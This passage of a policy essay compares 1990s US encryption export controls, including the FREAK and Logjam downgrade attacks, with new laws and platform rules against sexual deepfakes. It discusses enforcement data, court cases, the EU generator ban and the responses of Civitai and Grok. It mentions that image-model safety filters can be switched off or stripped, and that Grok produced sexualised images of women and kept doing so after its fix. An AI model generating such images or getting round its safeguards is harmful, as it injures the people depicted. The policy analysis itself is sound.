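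Much of this evidence comes from companies that wanted to abolish the controls and had reason to exaggerate the harm. But the difference between the two versions of Navigator is hard to explain without the controls. Netscape made both versions at the same time, and only the one that foreigners could obtain had weak encryption.

### The courts and the end of the controls

The controls also faced First Amendment challenges, which the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* reviewed. The best-known came from Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that source code is speech and that the government could not require a licence to publish it.

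A federal district court agreed that source code is speech and, in December 1996, held the licensing scheme unconstitutional. An appeal panel ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in May 1999. The full appeal court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. His victory on appeal therefore never became binding precedent, though officials had learned from it that they might lose.

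The government had been relaxing its export controls in stages. In late 1996, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, it moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products if they submitted plans for "key recovery", a feature that would let a third party retrieve a user's key. Officials had failed to keep strong encryption inside the country, so they tried to use export licences to shape what companies would build next.

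On 14 January 2000 the Commerce Department published much looser rules, which removed the limit on key length for ordinary customers. The policy still included a review of products before sale, reports after export, and a licensing process for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). Netscape soon offered its 128-bit browser worldwide in 23 languages, according to InternetNews' *Netscape Goes International with Strong-Encryption Browser*. How quickly Netscape did this is further evidence that the law, rather than a lack of foreign demand, had kept the international version weak.

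Zimmermann gives some of the credit for the change to the movement that PGP started, and George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* suggests that the count by Hoffman and colleagues arguably contributed. Online shopping, industry lobbying and the Bernstein case all added pressure for the change at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each mattered.

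### FREAK and Logjam: weak settings that outlived the law

When someone opens a secure website, the browser and the server (the computer that hosts the site) first agree on an encryption method that both support. The designers of the 1990s protocols included some deliberately weak methods, known as export-grade encryption, to comply with the export rules. Modern browsers no longer requested these methods, but many servers still accepted them.

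In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who can intercept a browser's connection to a server, for example on a public Wi-Fi network, changes the browser's opening request so that it asks for export-grade encryption. The server replies with a weak key, and bugs in several major browsers make them accept it even though they never requested export-grade encryption. The attacker can then break the key and read or alter the traffic.

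The 512-bit keys in this attack were weak despite their length because they belonged to a different type of encryption, which attackers break by factoring a large number rather than by trying every key. In 2015, factoring the number for one key cost about $100 in rented computing time. Many servers kept the same weak key until someone restarted them, so breaking one key could expose many connections. Researchers demonstrated the attack on the website of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, and inserted content into it, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015).

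Logjam, which researchers disclosed two months later, exploited a different export-grade method. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) explains that most of the affected servers used one of two prime numbers. After a week of computing on each prime, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily after the FREAK announcement. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) gives later figures. "Trusted" servers in the table have a security certificate that browsers accept.

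| Servers that accepted export-grade encryption | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FREAK method, trusted servers | 3 March 2015 | 36.7% |
| FREAK method, trusted servers | 10 March 2015 | 6.5% |
| FREAK method, trusted servers | 25 March 2016 | 1.8% |
| FREAK method, all secure web servers | 3 March 2015 | 26.3% |
| Logjam method, trusted servers | March 2015 | 4.9% |
| Logjam method, secure sites among the million most popular | March 2015 | 8.4% |

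Fifteen years after the government relaxed the export rules, more than a third of trusted servers still supported an encryption method that existed only because of them. Most of those servers dropped it within a week of the announcement, so their operators can't have needed it much. They had probably never looked at the setting, or had kept it in case a very old browser connected. Popular sites changed more slowly, with the share supporting the method falling from 9.6% to 8.5% in the same week.

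These figures show how many servers were exposed, not how many people lost data to an attacker. The law was not the only cause. Programmers could have removed the weak methods at any time after 2000, and FREAK also required browser bugs. But Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the controls before engineers designed the protocol. Netscape was able to reverse a compliance decision in its own product, but once such a decision is part of a shared standard, thousands of other people have to reverse it too.

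### Did the controls fail?

In *Prepared Testimony of Roberta R. Katz*, Netscape's general counsel told Congress in 1996 that the controls did "not accomplish their stated objectives". That was a fair claim about access, because by the mid-1990s a determined person almost anywhere could get strong encryption for free, and the major powers designed their own. The National Research Council added that the hostile states of most interest to American intelligence were also the most likely to pirate American software.

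Most people are not that determined, however. To use invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people abroad send email and 30 of them care enough about privacy to install PGP. If ordinary email programs had strong encryption built in, an eavesdropper could read almost nothing. If export controls keep it out, the eavesdropper can read the messages of the other 970, even though all 30 who wanted encryption got it. The controls would therefore help an agency that collects messages in bulk, but not one interested only in the 30.

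The committee thought the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide considerably. It also noted that few people used encryption even in the United States, where it was legal, so a lack of interest probably explained part of the slow uptake abroad. The controls therefore changed people's behavior by an unknown amount, through the products they bought rather than through fear.

No survey measured norms before and after the law, but they seem to have moved little, or away from what the government wanted. Even with the 40-bit limit in place, corporate customers regarded the full-strength American versions as the standard and the exportable ones as weak. People around the world donated to Zimmermann's defence fund, which suggests that many saw him as a campaigner for privacy rather than an arms smuggler.

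The controls most clearly affected companies, changing which features they built, how they designed them and which version most customers received. If a rule on AI tools worked the same way, it would mainly affect people who use whatever an ordinary app offers, such as a curious teenager. Daniel, who has already set up a model on his laptop, would keep his access, as the PGP user did.

### Differences from a ban on AI content

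Foreigners did not break the export rule merely by encrypting an email with PGP, so the rule's history provides little evidence about whether making it an offence to create certain content would restrain someone like Daniel.

The United States also had unusual leverage because American firms made more than half of the world's information technology sales. No single country has that much leverage over open-weight models, which both American and Chinese companies publish. Defaults also matter more for encryption than for image generation, because the recipient of an encrypted message must be able to decrypt it, while an image generator works just as well if nobody else has one.

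Public opinion undermined the export controls because few people thought it wrong to share a program that protected private messages, and skilled volunteers were proud to help. Sexual deepfakes attract far more disapproval, so public opinion could reinforce a ban on the tools used to make them.

The side effects would differ too. Weak encryption exposed lawful users to thieves, and in 2015 those at risk included shoppers who had never heard of the export rules. A filter against sexual deepfakes can also burden lawful users, for instance by refusing to produce a medical illustration, but it does not expose their bank details. If such a filter became standard in image software and stayed there long after people had forgotten the law, it would still protect people.

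## Offences for making sexual deepfakes

Until recently, most laws on sexual deepfakes applied only to people who shared them. Some governments have now made it an offence to create them. Unlike the old encryption controls, these creation offences apply to users at home as well as to anyone in business. The UK Parliament has separately outlawed making or supplying tools for creating such images, in a provision on *Purported intimate image generators*. The evidence on creation offences so far consists of court cases, official counts and surveys.

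### What the laws cover

Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, Daniel commits an offence if he intentionally creates an image that looks like a photograph or film of his colleague in an intimate state, without her consent and without reasonably believing that she consents. Prosecutors don't have to prove that he wanted to upset her, found the image arousing or planned to show it to anyone. He has a defence if he proves that he had a reasonable excuse. Within two years, ministers must review how that defence is working.

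The image has to look like a photograph or film, so an obvious cartoon doesn't count. Editing a nude photograph, such as by brightening it, doesn't count either unless it adds new intimate detail or a new person. Asking someone for a deepfake is a crime even if that person lives abroad or never produces anything. Posting a general request on a forum counts as asking, and so does accepting an offer.

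Only magistrates' courts can try these offences, and the maximum sentence is six months in prison, a fine, or both. According to the note to *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, a court can also take away the image and anything that contains it, such as a laptop. If Daniel's laptop is worth £1,500, a conviction would cost him £2,500 rather than the £1,000 fine assumed earlier. With the invented 0.36% chance of punishment, his expected penalty rises from £3.60 to £9, still far below the £50 he would pay for the image.

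Other places punish the same conduct more severely. Everything in the table except the English penalty comes from *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly.

| Place | What is a crime without any sharing | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Creating an image or asking for one | 6 months |
| South Korea | Creating | 7 years |
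| South Korea | Possessing, buying, saving or watching | 3 years |
| Netherlands | Producing or possessing | 1 year |
| Victoria | Producing | 3 years |
| New South Wales | Altering or simulating a real person's image or voice | 3 years |
| South Australia | Creating with AI | 2 years |
| Florida | Generating or soliciting | 5 years |
| Australia (federal law) | Nothing, because the offence is transmission | 6 years, or 7 if the sender also made it |
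| United States (federal law) | Nothing, because the offence is publishing or threatening to publish | 2 years |

Most of these offences are new. The English one took effect on 6 February 2026, and Bailie describes those in New South Wales and South Australia as recent. Victoria's dates from July 2023 and the Dutch one from 2020. In October 2024, South Korea banned possession and viewing and dropped the requirement that the maker intend to distribute the image. Australia's federal offence dates from 2024, and the American TAKE IT DOWN Act from May 2025.

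Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act alone, Daniel could legally make the image and keep it, but posting it or threatening to would be a crime. Canada and Ireland also limit their offences to sharing and threats, with maximum prison terms of ten and seven years respectively, so a law with harsh penalties doesn't necessarily cover private conduct. An EU directive requires member states to meet minimum standards on sharing by June 2027, but it lets each country decide how to treat private creation.

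Possession offences make a case easier to prove. If police find a deepfake of the colleague on Daniel's laptop, an English prosecutor has to show that he made it or asked for it, and that he did so after the law took effect and within the past three years. Daniel could claim that a stranger sent it to him. A Korean prosecutor could charge him with keeping it. (Florida also punishes possession, but only by someone who intends to promote the image maliciously.) Watching leaves fewer traces than making or keeping, so the Korean ban on watching is probably the hardest to enforce on its own.

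These laws protect real people, but prosecutors can't always show that an image depicts one. Jung (2026) reports in *Korea moves to criminalize AI-generated sexual content of fictional people* that a court in Goyang, South Korea, acquitted a man accused of sharing AI-made nudes on Telegram because the evidence didn't establish that there were any real victims. The bill Jung describes would extend the Korean penalties to images of fictional people who could pass for real ones. It would close the gap but also outlaw the nearest lawful substitute for deepfakes of real people. Someone who now generates pictures of invented adults to stay within the law would lose that reason not to use a real woman's face.

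### How cases reach the police

Greater Manchester Police (2026) searched a year of crime records, about 312,000, for the terms "deepfake", "synthetic media" and "AI generated media", and found eight crimes. In all eight, the material came up when someone first reported the crime, not later in an investigation. The search excluded fraud and would have missed a victim who spoke of "fake nudes", so the true number is probably higher. The eight cases still suggest that police mostly depend on somebody coming forward.

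A sexual deepfake can be prosecuted only if somebody else knows about it, and most of the men recently before the courts had shared their images. William Yeates, an Adelaide law student, was the first person prosecuted under Australia's federal deepfake law. He turned a teenager's graduation photo into pornography, which was posted through several X accounts, according to Mamamia's *'I was not yours to expose.'* (2026). The victim came across her photo on a pornographic website. Yeates was sentenced to two years and three months but avoided immediate jail, Tech Times UK's *Man Who Used AI to Turn Teen Girl's Graduation Photo Into Pornography* (2026) reports. In Queensland, a former software developer sent deepfakes of women and girls to their schools, according to InDaily Qld's *Mum speaks out after deepfake nudes sent to prestigious school* (2026).

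British cases look similar. Brandon Tyler, a bar worker in Essex, posted deepfakes of women he knew to a forum that glorified rape. He received five years for harassment and for sharing intimate images, according to the BBC's *Man jailed for using AI to create deepfake porn*. In July 2026, an English court sentenced a man named Orchard to 40 months for sharing doctored images of three women and encouraging others online to harass one of them, according to *Defendant jailed for sharing hundreds of doctored intimate images of women*, by the barristers' chambers 2KBW. Both sentences are several times the maximum for creating such images, so the new offence would add little to the punishment of men like these.

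Sharing a sexual deepfake with just two people can be enough for a conviction. In Glasgow, a man named Brooks used an AI program to make a school friend appear naked in two Instagram photos and sent the results to two friends. He admitted disclosing an intimate photograph, according to STV News' *Man created deepfake naked images of school friend using AI*. Scotland had no offence of creating such images, but could convict him for sharing them.

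The case of a Seoul police officer shows how sharing deepfakes can expose a much larger private collection. An undercover investigator spent several months in a Telegram chat room before identifying the officer as a suspected distributor. The search warrant initially mentioned three deepfakes. Police found about 2,600 on the devices they seized, along with other illegal material, according to *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes* (Jung, 2026). They allege that he used AI apps to make more than 400 deepfakes of people he knew over four years and distributed dozens of images. If so, he kept most of what he made to himself. He could probably have continued undetected if he had stayed out of the chat room.

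People who generate images locally avoid the risk that a hosted service will report them. Reports about a Grok user helped start a criminal investigation into child abuse images, according to IBTimes UK's *xAI Sues Grok User Already Charged with CSAM* (2026). But a company's records help police only if the company hands them over. IBTimes UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice as X Fails To Hand Over* (2026) describes several British cases involving Grok in which police struggled to identify suspects and victims said X had not answered requests for information.

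Few complaints of intimate image abuse lead to a charge. In *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates*, Jones reports figures collected from 25 police forces in England and Wales for Refuge, a domestic abuse charity. Between July 2021 and February 2026, the forces recorded 21,905 offences and charged or summonsed someone in 1,047 (4.8%). Many of the offences presumably involved real photographs rather than deepfakes, and some recent cases may still lead to charges. In 56% of cases, police had identified a suspect but charged nobody, most often because the victim withdrew or could no longer support the investigation.

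The invented figures for Daniel included a 10% chance of punishment once police pursue an image he has shown or posted, which now looks too high. With 4.8% instead, his chance of punishment by that route would fall from 0.20% to about 0.10%, even if every charge led to a conviction.

Refuge's staff also describe police who were slow to take a suspect's device, or who invited him to a voluntary interview and so gave him time to delete the evidence. This would be a particular problem for a creation offence, because an image that was never shared may exist only on the maker's machine, whereas the recipient or the platform may have a copy of a shared image.

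### Convictions for images that stayed private

By December 2026, the English offence of creating a sexual deepfake had been in force for ten months, but no British conviction for making a deepfake of an adult locally and never sharing it seems to have been reported in the news. From July 2025 to the end of February 2026, West Midlands Police recorded 709 offences of sharing or threatening to share intimate images and none of creating or requesting a deepfake, although the new offence was in force for only the last three weeks of that period.

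Ten months isn't long for a criminal case. Yeates committed his last offence in February 2025 and was sentenced in October 2026, while Orchard's offences dated from 2023 and 2024. Some creation cases may therefore reach court later.

The closest examples involve images of children, which were already illegal to create under older laws. In September 2025, monitoring software on the device of a 51-year-old man from Harlow alerted officers that he had accessed indecent images through an AI app. They found 13 realistic AI images of children, and he admitted nine counts of making indecent images, according to Essex Police. In May 2026 he was sentenced to four years in prison and three on extended licence. He was charged with making the images rather than sharing them, but police detected the offence only because their software was already on his device. It is also unclear whether the app ran on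 that device.

*Objectionable AI* (Neal, 2026) reports that a New Zealand court jailed Blair Noble in April 2026 for creating images on his phone that showed him sexually exploiting children. He had superimposed children's faces on adult bodies, and the results were clearly fake.

Prosecutors can often bring easier charges than making an image. Sussex Police found that a man named Castell had text-to-image software, and found evidence that he had distributed an AI-generated indecent image of a child. He admitted possession and distribution, and was not charged with making. Prosecutors may also rarely charge people with creating deepfakes of adults when they can prove that the maker shared the images.

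### What the Korean figures can show

South Korea has one of the most comprehensive deepfake laws, and its police have actively looked for offenders. In a 2025 crackdown, they found 1,553 deepfake offences, 35.2% of all cybersex crimes they detected (Jung, 2026, *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*). Of the 3,557 people they caught for cybersex crimes of all kinds, 1,761 were teenagers (49.5%, although the article gives 47.6%). In the deepfake cases, more than 90% of suspects were in their teens or twenties.

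Teenagers may account for a smaller share of the people who make deepfakes than of those who are caught. A boy who passes a picture of a classmate around a school is easier to catch than an older man who keeps a collection on his hard drive. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police, said that many young offenders seemed to treat the images as entertainment to share among friends, and that many say they did not realise it was a serious offence.

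Suspects have an obvious reason to say that. If it's true, though, the prospect of seven years in prison can't have deterred them, because they didn't know about it or didn't think it applied to a joke. A law might still influence such teenagers if a teacher explains it or a friend mentions it. Speakers at the forum where Cho presented his figures called for more education for the same reason.

The Korean media regulator also counts the deepfake sex videos that it receives for review. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) gives the following totals:

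| Year | Videos sent for review |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,913 |
| 2022 | 3,574 |
| 2023 | 7,187 |
| 2024 | 23,109 |
| 2025 | 15,808 |
| 2026, January to August | 17,378 |

If videos keep arriving at the same rate, the total for 2026 will be about 26,000, the highest yet.

The count in this table fell by almost a third in the year after the stricter law arrived in late 2024, then rose again. Deterrence that faded could explain this pattern, but so could changes in reporting and technology. The regulator counts only videos that somebody found and sent in, which excludes anything that stays on its maker's computer. The scandal over deepfakes on Telegram broke in 2024 and probably led many people to look for such videos and report them, so some of the fall in 2025 may only mean that fewer people were looking. By 2026 the tools had also improved, so more people could make a convincing video.

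Police figures have the same weakness. The number of recorded cases is the product of several things:

recorded cases = images made × share discovered × share reported × share recorded

Suppose people make 10,000 images a year, someone discovers 4% of them, a quarter of those discoveries lead to a complaint, and police record every complaint. They would record 100 cases. Now suppose that a new law reduces the number of images to 8,000, but publicity raises the discovery rate to 5% and persuades half of those who discover an image to complain. The police would then record 200 cases. The count has doubled even though the law cut the number of images by a fifth. (These numbers are invented. With others, the count could fall while people made more images.)

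Several of these factors changed in England and Wales within a few weeks. In January 2026, reports spread that people were using Grok to undress women in photographs. The controversy prompted the government to bring the creation offence into force, according to *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, a note by the law firm Wiggin. Until 6 February, Cleveland Police had no separate crime type for deepfakes, so they could not say how many cases they had dealt with. On 25 February, police launched an online service for reporting intimate image abuse, described in the NPCC's *New online reporting service for victims of intimate image abuse* (2026). Recorded deepfake offences would almost certainly have risen after that, whatever effect the law had on people's behavior. If fewer people made such images later in the year, this might be because the controversy over Grok had died down.

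Counts that use different definitions can also mislead. Korean authorities received reports of 31 deepfake sex crimes in 2020 and 550 in 2024, according to a state-funded institute. Those figures come from annual statistics on reported crime, while the 1,553 offences from the 2025 crackdown come from a police campaign to find such offences. The difference between the 2024 and 2025 figures is therefore not evidence that the crime almost tripled in a year.

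Anonymous surveys avoid some of these problems, because they can cover images that never reached the police. In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), Umbach, Henry and colleagues surveyed over 16,000 people in ten countries. Of these, 2.2% said they had been victims of deepfake pornography and 1.8% admitted some form of perpetration. People reported both even in countries with specific laws, which the researchers took as a sign that the laws don't deter enough. That may be right, but the survey can't show how many more people would have offended without the laws.

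Researchers could make a better comparison within the UK. In August 2026, Bailie described creation offences in Scotland and Northern Ireland as proposals on which the governments had consulted. People there use the same apps as people in England and follow much of the same news. If researchers asked the same anonymous questions on both sides of the border, before and after each law took effect, they could separate the effect of the law from that of better tools or a scandal. The comparison would probably understate the law's effect somewhat, because some Scots will have heard about the English offence and assumed it applied to them.

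### What people know and think

*Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales for the police's chief scientific adviser, found that only 14% were aware of the legislation then in force. At the time of the survey, in April 2025, sharing sexual deepfakes was a crime but creating them was not. Parliament passed the creation offence two months later, and the Grok affair has since brought it much more publicity, so more people may know about it now.

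*New Research Highlights Public Attitudes Towards Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes*, a summary from Science & Technology in Policing, which commissioned the survey, wrongly gives the maximum sentence for creating such an image as two years. The maximum in the Act is six months. Overstating the penalty probably does little harm to deterrence, but the error shows how easily even an official source could misinform a reader who wants to know the law.

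In the same survey, 92% agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful, but around a quarter accepted or felt neutral about viewing, creating, sharing or selling them without the subject's consent. At least about 17% must therefore have held both views. Most respondents also thought that other crimes, such as phone theft, were more harmful.

This affects enforcement as well as norms. Desroches and colleagues warn that victims may hesitate to go to the police if they don't expect to be taken seriously. A law that persuaded people to take the harm more seriously could therefore raise the actual chance of punishment, even if the police did nothing new.

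Respondents who found sexual deepfakes acceptable were more likely to be men under 45, to watch pornography, to feel positively about AI and to hold misogynistic views. Men like this are also more likely than most to have a use for a local image model. If Daniel's friends resemble him, they may disapprove less than people do nationally. Fourteen percent of respondents said they had seen a sexual deepfake of someone they knew. Some of them presumably had to decide, like Daniel's friend, whether to object.

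The survey gives researchers a baseline from before the creation offence, but a later survey with the same questions would reflect the effects of the Grok scandal as well as the law. Comparing people who know about the offence with people who don't would not solve this, because people who already care about the subject are more likely to have heard of the offence. Researchers could instead tell a random half of their respondents about the offence, then ask all of them what they and their friends think of making such images, much as the Bangladeshi experiment did with child marriage.

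## How companies respond to rules that cannot reach the user

A creation offence can restrain Daniel only through what he knows, fears or believes, whereas a rule for companies can change which tools he finds even if he has never heard of the rule. Almost everyone who makes a sexual deepfake depends on a company at some point, if only on the site that hosts the model they download.

### Why a company obeys when its users don't

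Model hosts and app stores are easy to find and fine, as the sellers of encryption software were. Daniel is very unlikely to be detected at home, but a website that anyone can visit is almost certain to be.

Companies also depend on other companies. A website needs a hosting firm, a domain name and usually a way to take card payments, and an app needs a place in Apple's or Google's store. Any of these partners can end the relationship under its own terms without proving anything in court.

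A hypothetical model host earns £1 million a year, including £50,000 from models of real people, and would lose £500,000 if its card processor left. It should delete those models if keeping them raises the chance of losing the processor by more than 10 percentage points. A site whose only service is undressing people in photographs would have to close to obey the rules, because all its revenue comes from the forbidden images. It therefore has a strong incentive to carry on until it loses its suppliers and then reopen under another name. Rules for companies should therefore work best on firms that earn only a small share of their revenue from the forbidden use.

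A company may withdraw a tool because it has a direct legal duty to do so and wants to avoid a fine, which is ordinary deterrence. But it may also withdraw a tool that is still legal because its managers have concluded from a new law that the public won't tolerate the tool or that stricter rules are coming, which is an expressive effect. Pressure from partners can also be an expressive effect, if a bank drops a client because a law has made the client's business look disreputable. If the bank drops the client to avoid a fine of its own, the law is still working through deterrence.

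### What the European ban requires

The EU's ban on generators of sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026, is a direct duty. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider may not put such a system on the market in either of two cases:

- Producing the material is the system's intended purpose.
- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that takes no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

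The second case covers general image generators and chatbots. Their providers can filter the training data, train the model to refuse, check prompts and outputs, or act on reports of abuse. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. An imperfect filter can therefore be legal, but a company that never improves its filter may fall below the standard as others improve theirs.

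For adults, the ban covers only realistic depictions of an identifiable person who hasn't explicitly consented. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, digital rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz says this sets a "significantly higher threshold" for protecting victims. The identifiability requirement should matter little for an app that undresses people in photographs, since those people are usually real. It could matter more for a model that works from written descriptions, because a regulator would have to show that the output resembles a specific person.

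National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office enforce the ban. The Commission handles systems built into very large platforms, which should include Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

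The maximum fine is the higher of those two figures for most companies, but the lower for small and medium-sized ones, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). An undressing site with a turnover of €500,000 would therefore face a fine of at most €35,000. An order to withdraw the product would hurt it far more, if the authorities could find the owner. A week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

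### Who answers for an altered open-weight model

Alexandersson (2026) explains in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* ("The EU now regulates what AI may create") that the AI Act exempts some open-source systems from its rules, but not prohibited ones. Someone who releases an open image generator therefore needs safeguards too, if sexual deepfakes are a foreseeable result.

Whether the original developer is responsible depends largely on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Early releases of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that users could switch off by changing a line of code. A regulator could well decide that such a change is foreseeable and minor, which would leave the developer responsible. If users first have to retrain the model on pornography, the developer has a much better defence.

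The person who makes the alteration can also be liable. Köver reports that if someone deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, the result counts as a new system for which that person is responsible. This would cover someone who turns Stable Diffusion into an undressing app and offers it to others. It shouldn't cover Daniel, who puts nothing on the market when he strips the safeguards from the copy on his laptop. (Alexandersson writes that the ban applies to private individuals as well, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out personal, non-professional use.)

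It is less clear whether the ban covers someone who uploads only the weights, or an add-on file that reproduces one woman's face. The ban applies to AI systems, and a file of numbers does nothing until someone loads it into a program. Alexandersson thinks it far from obvious that distributing weights falls under the ban. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so the answer may become clearer.

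Developers benefit from a narrow reading of the ban. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the ban but asked for careful limits. According to Köver, the group fears that making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. That is a real drawback of broad liability, but a narrow reading could exempt the add-on files that make a general model good at depicting a particular person.

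### Removal duties and the British rules

Since 19 May 2026, the American TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms that host users' content to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on deepfakes of European politicians, reports that the UK has also introduced a 48-hour limit. It criticizes EU law for still setting no fixed deadline and for depending on victims to find and report the images.

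A removal duty can't affect an image that stays on Daniel's laptop, but it can make posting less rewarding, which should matter to people who want an audience. The duty doesn't clearly apply to the tools either, because a model file contains no picture of anyone. The American law could therefore require a site to delete an image within two days but allow it to keep the model that produced it.

The UK also makes it a crime to create or supply tools that generate sexual deepfakes, whereas the EU treats such tools as unsafe products. A criminal conviction may frighten an individual developer in Britain more than a fine on a company would, but an anonymous owner abroad has little to fear from either.

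### Civitai and its payment partners

Until 2025, Civitai was the main public source of models of real people. Hawkins and colleagues found that the first appeared in November 2022, the month the site launched, and that users were uploading almost 2,400 a month by December 2024. Over 1,000 were of people known from Instagram, including someone with fewer than 10,000 followers.

Civitai's rules left room for this. They prohibited sexual pictures of real people on the site but not models that could make such pictures, so an uploader only had to choose decent sample images. Hugging Face's rules were stricter on paper, since they required the consent of anyone depicted. Hawkins and colleagues checked popular variants of two model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on both sites at the end of 2024:

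| Site | Variants checked | Made to depict real people |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 5,158 | 197 (3.8%) |
| Civitai | 10,191 | 1,884 (18.5%) |

The stricter rule may have kept some of these models off Hugging Face, even though the company seemed to enforce it only after complaints. But two other differences could also widen the gap. The sites attract different users, and on Civitai the researchers looked only at add-on files, the format most people use to copy a face.

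A better comparison is between two kinds of model on Civitai. The site also banned photorealistic models of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found none there. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and removing another five to ten a month. With the same technology, the company could evidently keep one kind of model off its public pages while tens of thousands of another kind stayed up. The difference was how much it wanted to keep each kind off, and the law strongly influenced that, since child sexual abuse material is illegal in most countries.

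In May 2025 Civitai reversed its policy and removed models and images of real people, including non-sexual ones. It told users that potential payment partners required the change and that regulation was moving in the same direction. President Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act that month, but the Act dealt with published images and did not require Civitai to delete any models. The EU had not yet banned generators.

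Civitai is the best example of a company citing the law's direction while going further than the law required. It is hard to say how much the law contributed. Civitai was also losing its card processor over adult content in general, and payment companies had been wary of pornography for years before anyone legislated on deepfakes. They may have been protecting their own reputations. The threat to its income probably made Civitai act, and the new laws may have helped make that threat credible.

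Hawkins and colleagues counted about $1,500 in total tips to the creators of the models of real people. The site itself may have earned more from the traffic, but a host has little reason to risk losing card payments over a category that earns so little.

### MrDeepFakes, the app stores and Grok

MrDeepFakes, then the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed in early May 2025, about a week after Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A notice on the site said that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn and that data had been lost, but it didn't name the provider or mention the law. Journalists in several countries had also been investigating who ran the site, and within days of its closure they identified a man they believed to be a key administrator. The new law may have worried the provider, the administrators or both, but the timing alone can't show that. The case does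 show that losing one supplier can close a site that had survived years of criticism.

App stores have mostly acted after publicity. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found 55 apps that could digitally undress people on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store. Apple then removed 28 and Google suspended several. Both companies already had rules against such apps, so the report seems to have prompted them to enforce rules they had neglected.

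The law is now adding to that pressure. On the day the EU's ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of undressing apps. It used the Digital Services Act, an older law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission says app stores are often the main way people get these apps. Removing an app from a store affects every user who wouldn't know where else to find it.

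The Grok episode is the clearest case of a company changing a product under pressure from governments. In late December 2025, Grok's developer, xAI, added an image-editing feature, and users quickly began using it to make sexualised images of women and girls. Over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January 2026, Grok posted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, according to an analysis by the researcher Genevieve Oh that Bloomberg reported.

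X first limited the feature to paying customers. In mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. By then the British government had threatened to ban X and Grok, according to the Harvard Gazette. The European Commission, the British and Irish data protection regulators, and Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened formal investigations, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Neither the EU ban on generators nor the English creation offence was in force when X made its announcement, but older laws on data protection, platform safety and images of children were. X was therefore probably responding to legal risk as well as public anger. Journalists who tested Grok after the announcement could still get it to produce sexualised images.

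Rebecca Tushnet told the Harvard Gazette in January 2026 that none of the big models other than X's would let people do this, although no American law required such guardrails. OpenAI and Google were blocking these requests long before the EU ban, presumably to protect their reputations and their business with schools and employers. A study that only counted the companies with filters in 2027 would credit the ban with safeguards that already existed.

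The scandal also helped produce the law. A group of 57 MEPs pushed for a ban, and EU lawmakers agreed on one in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. In the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, who helped steer the ban through Parliament, said the apps had "the purpose of humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people, mostly women. Companies that cut back their image tools during 2026 may have been reacting to the scandal, the law's message or the coming fines, and the timing doesn't show which.

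### What happened to the supply

No single set of figures measures the supply of tools the same way before and after these changes. The count by Hawkins and colleagues ends in December 2024, so it is a useful baseline but does not measure the effect of Civitai's removal.

By then, people had downloaded each of Civitai's models of real people about 430 times on average. Deleting a model from the site left those copies in place. Anyone who had one could upload it elsewhere, and many did. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 models of real people that had previously been on Civitai, after users organised to save and re-upload them.

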